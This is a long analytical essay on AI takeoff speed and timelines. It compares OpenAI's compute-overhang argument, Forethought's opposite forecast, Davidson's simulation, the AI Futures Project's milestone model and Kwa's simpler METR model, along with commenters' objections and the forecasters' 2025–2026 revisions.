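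Stefan Schubert offered a counterexample to the claim that a gradual takeoff implies shorter timelines. If a sudden takeoff gives us AGI tomorrow, a gradual one could not have given it to us that soon. Another commenter, Rohin, replied that Schubert was comparing two levels of difficulty. If someone can build AGI tomorrow, people already know enough to build it today. If a gradual takeoff is still to come, they don't yet know enough, which is part of why it will be gradual. The post's author agreed with Rohin, and added that someone who expects a sudden takeoff soon probably thinks the threshold for explosive growth is very low.

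Rohin's reply is right about the comparison, but it doesn't justify the words "for every choice of AGI difficulty". If AGI is one day's work away and AI has not yet sped up research, takeoff can last at most a day, so there is no gradual takeoff with the same difficulty to compare it with. The commenter who proposed the halfway milestone saw two options: treating an impossible gradual takeoff as a very late one, which would make Schubert's case a counterexample, or saying that the comparison has no answer.

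The author handled the opposite case less carefully. Schubert was puzzled that the post linked gradual takeoff to long timelines when improvements in AI are hard. The author replied that a sudden takeoff would then be impossible, so a gradual one would still come "sooner than never". But if an impossible takeoff counts as one that never comes, the claim is false in Schubert's case, where the sudden takeoff comes tomorrow and the gradual one never does. It is better to limit the claim to levels of difficulty at which both kinds of takeoff are possible.

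The author also admitted to using "long timelines" sometimes to mean long by the standards of people who discuss AI forecasts, and sometimes to mean longer than on the other path. If improvements are hard, a gradual takeoff can arrive late by the first standard but still earlier than a sudden one would have.

Christiano's definition makes a very early gradual takeoff hard to achieve. One commenter interpreted it to mean that no doubling of output can take less than a quarter as long as the one before. US output last doubled over 23 years, from 1998 to 2021. Under that rule, the next doubling would take at least 5.75 years and the one after it at least 1.4, so about seven years would pass before output could double in less than a year. The commenter put the wait at eight years or more. A sudden takeoff could happen well before then, so the earliest possible AGI dates all involve a sudden takeoff.

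The same commenter suggested more simply that, for any given level of AI difficulty, faster growth before takeoff implies shorter timelines. This is true because faster growth reaches a fixed level of capability sooner.

Another reader accepted the simpler claim but called it almost trivial. This reader thought the post sounded deeper than it was because it switched between a trivial truth and a substantive claim that may not hold in general. The substantive claim is that weaker AI will speed up research considerably before AGI arrives. If it does, m is well above 1 and the length of takeoff matters a great deal to the date of AGI; otherwise, it matters little.

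Another comment questioned the link between research and economic value. Businesses need time to learn how to use a new model, so when research is moving quickly, a developer may not sell its current model if a better one is coming soon. Slower research gives it more reason to earn money from each model. Fast research before AGI could therefore coincide with little visible growth in output, and Christiano's test might classify a path with useful early systems as sudden. The author replied that definitions of takeoff based on capability were much better than ones based on output. Such definitions avoid the measurement problem, but the argument is still somewhat weaker, because developers who don't sell their models don't earn revenue to fund more research.

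### When the forecaster doesn't know how hard AGI is

Forecasters don't know how hard AGI is, so they can't apply the fixed-difficulty result directly. In the following example, a forecaster considers four scenarios equally likely, all with a pace of 2.5 units a year after AI becomes useful.

| AGI requires | AI becomes useful at | Takeoff lasts | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 15 units | 2 years | Year 17 |
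| 20 units | 10 units | 4 years | Year 14 |
| 40 units | 25 units | 6 years | Year 31 |
| 40 units | 20 units | 8 years | Year 28 |

If she knows how much progress AGI requires, a takeoff two years longer always means that AGI arrives three years earlier. But if she learns only that takeoff will last at least six years, she can rule out both scenarios in which AGI is easy, and her average arrival date moves from year 22.5 to year 29.5. A slower takeoff is then evidence that AGI will arrive later, even though it would make AGI arrive sooner at either level of difficulty.

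Davidson's forecasts have the same pattern. He ran his simulation with median AGI requirements of about 1e36 and 1e31 operations, and gave his own probabilities for each.

| | Median requirement 1e36 | Median requirement 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of 100%-AI | 2043 | 2033 |
| Median takeoff in the simulation | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Davidson's probability of takeoff under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
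| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If AGI is easier to build, it arrives almost ten years sooner and takeoff is also shorter. One reason takeoff is shorter is that the compute gap between 20%-AI and AGI can't exceed the increase in compute still needed to reach AGI. The largest training run at the time had used about 3e24 operations and had not produced 20%-AI. If AGI requires 1e31 operations, the gap is therefore at most about three-million-fold, while a requirement of 1e36 would allow a gap 100,000 times larger.

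Developers could also cross the gap faster if AGI came early. Davidson estimated that the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing power could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold from its level at the time, but that by 2030 only a 10- to 100-fold increase would remain possible. If AGI is easy to develop, developers will still have much of that room for growth when takeoff begins.

A very slow takeoff, by contrast, requires AGI to be very hard to build. Davidson found it difficult to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model unless AGI required at least 1e38 operations. AI with a huge economic impact would attract investment and speed up research, so developers would soon meet any requirement that was not extremely high.

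The simulation is weaker evidence for this pattern than the table suggests, because Davidson built part of the pattern into it. He assumed a medium correlation between the AGI requirement and the size of the gap. He assumed another between the requirement and the growth of investment, because spending can grow faster from a lower base. He thought the correlations between his inputs were probably too strong. The upper limit on the gap doesn't depend on those choices, but it allows a wide range of gaps at either requirement.

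These results concern factors that both bring AGI sooner and make takeoff faster. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* instead claims that reaching AGI early makes a slow takeoff more likely, partly because less unused computing power would have built up by then.

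## OpenAI and Forethought: opposite forecasts for an early AGI

The idea that an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, he wrote that shorter timelines would probably make takeoff slower, "due to less of a compute overhang". He divided possible futures into four quadrants, with short or long timelines and a slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination.

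Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) forecasts the opposite, that takeoff will be slower if AI takes over AI research late. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published the forecast as a rough research note and warned that it was less confident than usual in the conclusions.

| | OpenAI | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff starts with | The first AGI, meaning AI generally smarter than humans | AI that does all AI research and development |
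| Takeoff ends with | "More powerful successor systems" | Superintelligence, by implication |
| Measure | How long people have to solve safety problems and adapt | The rate of progress after the start |
| Why the date matters | Less compute overhang, easier coordination | Faster feedback loops come first, and harder progress delays AGI and slows takeoff |
| Held fixed | Altman doesn't say | Nothing; AGI may be harder in the late scenarios |

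Neither forecast gives a number of months or years. They also start from different points, since AI could do all AI research before it was better than people at everything else, but that doesn't explain why the forecasts are opposite. The bigger difference is in the reason AGI arrives late.

### What compute overhang means

Compute overhang is computing power that exists, or that companies could quickly buy, but that they don't yet use for AI. It lets AI progress leap without waiting for new chips. One way to measure it is:

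overhang = computation available chips could do / computation in the training run that produces AGI

In the table below, the units are invented, and the stock of chips doubles every two years, so it grows 32-fold in ten years.

| Case | Available computation | Run that produces AGI | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now | 100 | 50 | 2-fold |
| Same AGI, after a ten-year halt in research | 3,200 | 50 | 64-fold |
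| AGI now, and easy to train | 100 | 1 | 100-fold |
| AGI in ten years, because it is hard to train | 3,200 | 1,600 | 2-fold |

The first two rows support Altman. A commenter on *Sam Altman*, LessWrong's copy of his statement, explained Altman's reasoning that if people put off work on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. A participant in a later discussion imagined a 20-year delay in which computation became 256 times cheaper. Hardware that now costs $7 trillion would then cost about $27 billion.

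The last two rows show the opposite. The claim puzzled another reader of *Sam Altman* because companies could still greatly increase their computing power over the next few years. If AGI came very soon, much of that growth would still be possible. This reader pointed out that "ten-year timelines" can mean that researchers work for ten years and then succeed, or that they stop for ten years and then build AGI almost immediately. Altman's argument is much stronger in the second case.

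The same reader suggested that "overhang" might instead mean the gap between the computation used to build the first AGI and the computation that better algorithms would need. The reader thought short timelines clearly implied a smaller gap, but that depends on how developers reach AGI. If they reach it early by spending more on inefficient algorithms, the AGI will have more inefficiency left to remove.

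### The case that two outsiders made for OpenAI

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is a 2023 attempt to set out OpenAI's reasoning in full. Neither author worked at OpenAI or was in touch with its leaders, and neither fully accepted the argument. Altman usually said only "slow", but they added "continuous" because they thought it made the case stronger and was probably what he meant.

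The addition matters because they hoped developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safe, for example by using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This might work even in a fairly fast takeoff if the steps between generations were small, but it could fail even in a slow takeoff if there were a large jump.

They also accepted that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be safer than a slow takeoff soon, because people would have more time before takeoff and the same amount during it. Their case for short timelines therefore depends on an early AGI making a slow takeoff more likely. They gave two main reasons to expect this.

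One reason was that developers could coordinate more easily early on. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier. All were Western, most acknowledged the risks, and they needed so much computing power that they were easy to identify. Later there might be more companies, including Chinese ones, which would make agreement harder. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. Such an agreement could slow takeoff even if companies had plenty of unused chips, so this reason doesn't depend on overhang.

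The other reason was that overhang might be lower now than later. New computing technology or a sudden influx of money could abruptly increase the supply of computing power. A ban on large training runs could also let unused computing power build up until the ban ended.

Even if both reasons are right, an early AGI leaves people less time before takeoff. Christiano gave a way to weigh this loss in a comment quoted under *Sam Altman*. Losing one year now to gain half a year later breaks even if later time is twice as valuable. He thought later time was significantly more valuable, because safety research becomes more useful as the risks get closer. But he also thought faster AI progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. Someone can therefore accept the trade in principle and still think developers should now slow down.

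### Why Forethought expects a late takeoff to be slower

Forethought compares three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, it expects AI capabilities to rise rapidly, mainly through better software. It expects slower progress in the 2035 scenario and the slowest in the 2045 scenario, where people might have a lot of human-level AI labour available during takeoff.

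Its first reason is that AI can speed up its own development through three feedback loops: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and helping produce more chips. These loops run at different speeds, and Forethought expects AI to automate the faster ones earlier. An early takeoff would then come mostly from software improvements, while a late one would be more likely to depend on chip production, which takes longer to expand.

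This reason is incomplete. In all three scenarios takeoff starts when AI does all AI research, so AI can already improve its own software. For the late takeoff to be slower, those improvements must have less effect by then, perhaps because researchers have already found the easier ones. But the world in 2045 would also have more chips, and perhaps more automated factories, which could make takeoff faster.

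Forethought's second reason is stronger. If each improvement in AI is harder, more expensive or more time-consuming, AGI will arrive later and progress after it will also be slower. Davidson's model has the same pattern. A late arrival would therefore be evidence that AI is hard to improve, but this does not imply that people could slow takeoff by delaying AGI.

Forethought agrees with OpenAI that a slower takeoff would be safer. It expects people to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones, which would be harder if capabilities rose quickly. Its two contributors also each estimated how good the long-term future would be if AI did not take over. Both gave the 2035 scenario the highest value, about 30 to 50 percent above the 2027 one. They ranked 2045 below 2035, largely because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. They warned that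 a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

### Can a company make takeoff slower?

A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* objected that companies can't just choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. OpenAI could accelerate its own work, and should judge that policy by its effects in different possible worlds. The commenter gave two examples:

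- If the technology makes takeoff fast and alignment is hard, humanity has no chance of survival with acceleration and a 1 percent chance without it.
- If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is only tricky, acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5 percent to 50 percent.

If both worlds are equally likely, acceleration gives an average chance of 25 percent, compared with 3 percent without it. The commenter therefore favoured acceleration in this example, despite the objection. But nearly all the benefit comes from assuming that acceleration would help greatly in the second world, which OpenAI's critics dispute.

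One of the post's authors agreed that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, and said developers probably have more direct control over timelines. Another reply, in the comments on *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, is that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls development, and that strong coordination could make takeoff far slower than the technology allows. This supports the coordination argument, but it is also a reason to pause before AGI if a pause would help establish that control.

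Racing could undo any gain from coordination. One commenter on *Sam Altman* thought the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and worsened coordination by intensifying competition between companies. Short timelines would help only if developers used the time to coordinate well. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* acknowledges in a footnote that a more intense race could also weaken the overhang argument. If companies compete to use every available chip, there may be less overhang later than there is now.

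By early 2024, Altman was trying to raise money for new chip factories, and the figure under discussion was $7 trillion. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* raised the further objection that, by his own reasoning a year earlier, a larger supply of computing power would make the transition to AGI more dangerous.

One defender of the plan replied that the danger comes from large numbers of idle chips that an AI could suddenly exploit, and that if new chips went straight into AI systems, developers could find problems as they scaled up. A critic answered that the factories would make whatever chips were most profitable, including general-purpose ones, and would lower prices across the industry. The defender accepted that the plan would make takeoff faster but wouldn't call it a "fast takeoff", a term they reserved for a takeoff many times too fast for people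 to respond to. Part of their disagreement was about the word "fast". The critic's main point still holds, because building more chips increases the computing power available during takeoff.

### Spending more to get there sooner

The illustrative model's author initially thought that early investment might soften takeoff, but the model gave the opposite result. Capability in the model depends on spending, computation per dollar and software efficiency, the same three factors that make up Davidson's effective compute.

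Takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to automate more than 90 percent of cognitive work. If developers spend more, they reach that level with less efficient software. The AI can then make more software improvements during takeoff, and make them quickly because it doesn't have to wait for new hardware.

Spending more also gives developers more AI researchers once training ends. As in Davidson's example of successive model generations, a training run 100 times larger allows ten times as many copies of the resulting AI. Under the model's assumptions, these copies make software progress about 3.2 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

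The model measures takeoff speed as the peak rate of progress, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of computation or its equivalent per year. When spending grows three times as fast before takeoff, this peak rises from 25.5 to 28 if the extra copies have no effect, and from 24 to 52 if they do. These rates are far too high to take literally, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* warns that the rates are illustrative and that several parameters were set arbitrarily.

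If AGI is far away, however, companies would reach their spending limit before takeoff, so spending more now wouldn't change the speed of takeoff. It would give researchers more time to study capable systems. In this model, takeoff is faster when the timeline is short because of higher spending. A short timeline can also go with a slower takeoff, if developers reach AGI with smaller training runs and more efficient software.

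One commenter thought the model underestimated the benefits of spending quickly. The limit on spending rises as chip production expands and the stock of AI chips grows. If developers reach AGI sooner, the stock has had less time to grow. This is the best version of OpenAI's argument, but this effect has to outweigh the larger software overhang and the extra AI researchers.

### What is left to disagree about

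Much of the conflict disappears once we specify why AGI arrives late. If it arrives late because AI is hard to improve, takeoff is likely to be slow, as Forethought says. If researchers could have built AGI earlier but stopped work while chip production continued, they will have more unused computing power when they resume, as Altman says. Both can be true, since a pause could make takeoff faster even though it may still be slow because AI is hard to improve.

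A critic of Altman's chip plan used two thought experiments to show that changing when AGI arrives may or may not change takeoff speed. If a century of technological and economic progress happened overnight, extremely powerful AGI would exist tomorrow, after a takeoff of one day. If everyone instead slept for 20 years and then resumed work, AGI would arrive 20 years later, but takeoff would last just as long.

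It is still an open factual question whether computing power and spending would grow faster during an early takeoff or a late one. In an early takeoff, a company might be able to increase its largest training run a hundredfold by buying more of the world's chips. In a late takeoff, companies may already use most of the chips they can afford. But the total stock of chips would be much larger, so they could run more AI researchers, and AI might be better at expanding production.

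Davidson's estimates suggest that growth would be faster in an early takeoff, because he expected the largest training run's share of AI computing power to have much less room to grow by 2030. As long as the largest run grows faster than the stock of chips, overhang shrinks, so an earlier AGI would have more of it. OpenAI's overhang argument is therefore weak as a general forecast, but it works better against a pause that stops training runs while chip production continues.

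### What OpenAI has said since 2023

At a conference in December 2024, Altman was still predicting short timelines and a slow takeoff. Alex Heath reported for The Verge that Altman said AGI would come sooner than most people expected and matter much less. Altman expected "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence, similar to the period he had described in 2023.

Within months he was less sure, writing in an online question session in early 2025 that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than i thought a couple of years ago". According to the blog of VIVE, a virtual-reality company, he was answering a question about recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself. Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA* took "fast" to mean that such improvement would be rapid. The published quotation gives no duration or starting point for the takeoff.

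OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) concerns continuity instead. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a "discontinuous moment", but had come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It thought developers could therefore use what they learned from each system to make the next one safe. It also expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thought the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's world than today's world differs from the 1500s.

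MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* called this "doublespeak". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns against building superintelligence. Its writer suspected that OpenAI was using "continuous" to mean "slow and gradual", which would not fit centuries of change in a few years. The writer is right that predictable progress can still be too fast to manage. But OpenAI had said only that the transformation would start within a few years, not how long it would last. Its statement is therefore consistent, though it doesn't show that developers will have enough time to learn from each system.

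In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes his account of a cycle in which AI's expected economic value pays for data centres, which make more powerful AI possible. In 2023 he had defined takeoff as starting with the first AGI. He now seemed to include the investment and progress leading up to it, so a takeoff that is "gentle" in this sense could still end with a very short transition from AGI to superintelligence.

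Altman's remarks in 2026 were mostly about other parts of the curve. In February he said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" and that progress inside the leading companies was faster than he had anticipated, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). In August he said that the industry, himself included, had been too ambitious about timelines, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. In remarks quoted by CTech, he explained that he had expected much more disruption to software businesses soon after GPT-4 than happened. The February and August statements are compatible, because AI's abilities can rise faster than he expected while its economic effects arrive more slowly.

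Forethought's version of takeoff had not begun by September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. They also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours.

OpenAI has not withdrawn its 2023 statement. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* includes a notice, added in October 2025, that marks only the information about the company's structure as outdated. The preference for a slow takeoff also fits OpenAI's later statements. The forecast that an early AGI would make a slow takeoff more likely now looks weaker, since Altman came to think that AGI was close and that a fast takeoff was more plausible than he had previously thought.

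Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in a September 2026 OpenAI essay and wrote that the company would unilaterally hold off on further scaling if necessary. This fits Altman's 2023 statement that developers might need to slow down at critical points. But if chip production continues while OpenAI holds back, unused computing power could build up, which, by Altman's original argument, could make a later takeoff faster.

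## Forecasts that time takeoff from different milestones

OpenAI and Forethought disagreed about takeoff without saying how long it would last. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, does put numbers on it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December 2025, simulates AI progress and gives dates for a ladder of milestones. The group has mostly given up the term "AGI", because people define it so differently, and uses these instead:

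| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research and development, choosing experiments as well as the best human researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

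The group's main takeoff forecasts measure the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, so they start before AGI in the usual sense and end after it. Davidson stops timing at human-level AI, which is where Bostrom starts, as Open Philanthropy notes. All three could be describing the same few years and still report different durations.

### Three stages

Stage 1 of the model ends with the Automated Coder. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long a person would take to do them. The forecasters start by extending the trend in these measurements to the length at which they think AI could replace the coders. They then adjust for slower growth in chips and staff, for the help AI gives to researchers, and for the possibility that each doubling of task length is easier than the last.

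In stage 2, AI learns to do what the remaining human researchers do, which is to choose a direction, pick experiments and learn from the results. The group calls this skill "research taste". Suppose a company's Automated Coders can write the code for a hundred experiments, but the company has enough chips to run only ten, so progress depends mostly on which ten it runs. Stage 2 is shorter if AI already has good taste when the Automated Coder arrives, if its taste improves quickly, and if a shortage of chips for experiments doesn't waste too much of the extra coding.

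Stage 3 starts at the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, when AI improves itself without people. Superintelligence follows within months in some simulations, but in others self-improvement stalls and developers need many more chips to reach it.

### When each doubling is quicker than the last

A fast last stage usually requires each doubling of AI capability to take less time than the one before. New ideas get harder to find as research advances, but AI with better research taste learns more from each experiment. If taste improves fast enough, the doublings speed up even without more chips or better coding. The group calls this a "taste-only singularity".

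Let b be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before it. If the first doubling takes d years and b stays the same, then:

time for n doublings = d × (1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹)

If b is below 1, this total never exceeds d / (1 − b), however many doublings there are. For illustration, the table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| b | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
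|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About a week | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.6 years | 13 years |

None of these paths contains a jump. They differ only in whether progress speeds up or slows down along the way.

The forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* had a median b of about 0.7. In the newer model, the median is 1.2 with parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers. At that value, research taste alone would not sustain an explosion. But Lifland is very uncertain about b, which is below 1 in 38 percent of his simulations and below 0.7 in 17 percent.

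The bottom row of the table is too pessimistic as a forecast of takeoff because it leaves out growth in chip supply and further gains in coding, both of which the model includes. The trend in the top row can't continue indefinitely, since intelligence presumably has limits.

### Lifland's forecast

In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. He gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60 percent chance that it would follow within three years.

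Lifland had adjusted these figures from the model's results. With his parameters, the simulation put the Automated Coder in late 2030 and gave 26 and 43 percent for the two durations. He moved the arrival date later mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he didn't know about, and because AI companies might run short of training data. He forecast a faster takeoff because the model leaves out how AI could help design and produce chips and automate the wider economy. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer chips.

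Lifland's forecast therefore has takeoff starting about a year and a half later than in his model, but taking less time. Because these adjustments go in opposite directions, there is no sensible answer to whether he was more or less "bullish" than his model overall.

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland put the median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence at two years. His 80th percentile was ten years or a bit more, so he sees roughly a one-in-five chance that takeoff will last a decade or longer.

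### What moved in 2026

The group has revised its forecasts several times, and arrival and takeoff have not always moved together.

| Revision | Date of automated coding | Takeoff | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, compared with *AI 2027*'s model | About 3 to 5 years later | Slower | Less benefit from AI research help before full automation; slower gains in research taste |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | Slightly faster for Kokotajlo | Faster progress in AI coding |
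| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Somewhat slower in the model | New training runs take time |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, who had given mid-2032 in December, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

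Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, as one would expect if takeoff started sooner and lasted about as long. The only takeoff-related change that the AI Futures Project reported in April was a minor one to Kokotajlo's parameters.

In August the group added other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Its favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that it would be 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. The simplest version of the method then gives:

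log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that is about May 2028. This method gave a date similar to those from the older method based on task length and a third based on AI companies' revenue, which encouraged the AI Futures Project. But all three forecast only when takeoff starts. An AI company could reach an uplift of 20 on the forecast date and then take one year or ten to get to superintelligence.

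The forecasters revised their takeoff forecast in August because their model had left out the time developers need to train a new AI with better algorithms before benefiting from them. Including this time made very fast takeoffs less likely. But early results from a P-Zero Research test of research taste also led Lifland to assume that AI would improve at research taste somewhat faster. He and Kokotajlo both still expected takeoff to be faster than in the model.

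The August forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible and that governments, for example, don't slow it down. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this before, so the new dates may not be directly comparable with older ones.

Kokotajlo had said in December that he trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its arrival dates. He expected little new evidence about takeoff within a year, and thought arguments over how to model it mattered more. So far that looks mostly right. Data on AI coding changed the forecast arrival dates, while the largest reported change to the takeoff forecast came from fixing an omission in the model.

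Brendan Halstead, who joined the August forecast, adjusted the simulated takeoffs by capping the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped, with equal probability. To allow for bottlenecks the model might have missed, he also gave each simulation a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum for this period. These are reasonable guesses, but they show how much the forecasts of duration still depend on judgement.

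### An early start and a fast takeoff

In the December model, simulations with earlier arrival tend to have faster takeoff. The AI Futures Project picked out the runs that reached a "superhuman coder" in 2027. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder because the AI must match a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each. In 35 percent of these runs, the doublings shortened faster than in *AI 2027*'s median case, compared with 17 percent of all runs.

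This happens partly because some parameters make automation more useful both before and after the milestone. If AI labour greatly speeds up research, for example, the milestone arrives sooner and progress after it is faster. The forecasters also built in some of the correlation by assuming that AI which improves quickly at coding would tend to improve quickly at research taste. Lifland told AXRP that he expects growth in computing power to slow a lot in the 2030s, which would also tend to make a late takeoff slower.

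The result agrees with Forethought's forecast that a late takeoff would be slower, but it is not independent evidence for that forecast, because both rely on similar assumptions. It is also only a tendency, since even among the early runs, about two-thirds had doublings that shortened more slowly than in *AI 2027*'s median case or did not shorten at all.

Kokotajlo was not sure the correlation was right, even though his own model produced it. He partly expected a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then and the first methods to cross the threshold would probably use it inefficiently, leaving much room for improvement. This is close to Altman's argument about compute overhang. So the disagreement between OpenAI and Forethought also exists inside the AI Futures Project, even when the milestones are held fixed.

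### METR's 99 percent

The model is complex, which makes it hard to check. Thomas Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters and found that one of them, which controls whether doublings of task length get easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published an alternative with eight parameters, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

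Kwa's milestone is the automation of more than 99 percent of AI research and development. His median date is late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 in his more detailed observations. He put little weight on the exact date because he spent only about 15 hours on the work and based the parameters on educated guesses.

If AI can do a share f of research tasks, the model multiplies effective research labour by 1 / (1 − f), the same factor as Davidson's minimum speedup. Automating 99 percent of tasks multiplies the labour by 100. Progress speeds up by much less, because researchers also need chips. With the number of chips fixed, Kwa's parameter ranges imply that 100 times as much labour would produce only about 1.6 to 5 times as much research.

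The model never reaches full automation. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent without touching it:

f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)ᵛ

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how readily better AI turns into more automation. Going from 50 to 99 percent of tasks multiplies the left-hand side by 99, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, which implies growth of about 1,000-fold to 240-million-fold. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent would require a further increase of 32-fold to 16,000-fold. A forecaster who chose 99.9 percent as the milestone could therefore accept all of Kwa's assumptions and still give a later date.

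Lifland's December median for the Automated Coder and Kwa's median for 99 percent automation were only months apart, but they refer to different milestones. People may still choose which experiments to run when the Automated Coder arrives, whereas AI must be making most of those choices by the time it does 99 percent of all AI research. The forecasts are also not independent, because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Project's. The two models still make different assumptions, so subtracting one date from the other would not reliably estimate the length of stage 2.

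Kwa says his model forecasts timelines, not takeoff. It doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't show what would happen if AI became far better than people at choosing experiments. If that made research orders of magnitude more efficient, takeoff could be faster than his model implies.

Kwa made deliberately cautious assumptions, with no full automation and no superhuman research taste. In most of his simulations, AI software still becomes at least 1,000 times more efficient by 2035, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That claim is too strong for a model built on guessed parameters, but his results suggest that very powerful AI in the 2030s doesn't depend on the AI Futures Project's more aggressive assumptions.

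### When "AGI" means something milder

Lifland and Kwa define what they are forecasting, but many people just say "AGI". In her essay comparing fast and slow takeoff, Ajeya Cotra argues that people often water the term down. Planned Obsolescence says that those who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version. More of the progress to superintelligence then comes after "AGI", so these forecasters seem to expect a longer takeoff than they would under a stricter definition.

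Different definitions of "AGI" can alone link short timelines with slow takeoff. If 100 forecasters agree about every AI system that companies will build between now and superintelligence, half of them might still use "AGI" for an early system on that path and half for a much later one. Because they all expect superintelligence on the same date, a definition that puts AGI a year earlier makes takeoff a year longer. A survey would find that the forecasters with the shortest timelines expected the slowest takeoff, even though they disagree with the others only about what "AGI" means. Somebody might mistakenly attribute this pattern to compute overhang or easier coordination.

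The AI Futures Project's simulations show the opposite link because they keep the milestones fixed and vary how AI progresses. Cotra expects the same pattern in the real world. If takeoff is slower, she thinks AI that can do all of scientists' intellectual work will probably also arrive later. This is consistent with her point about milder definitions.

Cotra offers no survey showing how common the milder usage is. One could test her claim by asking people who expect AGI soon what they think it will be able to do, and when they expect superintelligence. If short timelines and slow takeoff were no longer linked once everyone used the same milestone, differing definitions would have caused the link.

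### Years of progress per year

Cotra's own comparison avoids the word "AGI" by measuring how fast physical technology advances once AI can do scientists' intellectual work. The rate is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, made in each calendar year. If a century of progress took one month, for example, the rate would be 1,200.

On her fast view, AI that does all AI research improves its own software and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly improves during those months, then makes centuries of progress almost at once. AI's cognitive abilities would still rise smoothly, if rapidly, from 2026 to 2029. An engineer inside an AI company could therefore see a continuous takeoff while people outside saw an abrupt one.

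On her slow view, AI also speeds up its own development, but only once machines can do both the research and the physical work of producing AI. This makes the acceleration more gradual, and people would see some of its physical effects before AI could fully automate science.

Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of extreme risks from AI expect no takeoff at all. On this view, AI makes research modestly faster, or just keeps it at its previous pace when it would otherwise have stagnated. Someone can hold this view and still expect "AGI" next year. Cotra thinks many sceptics do expect it very soon but believe AI will take far longer to change much outside the computer.

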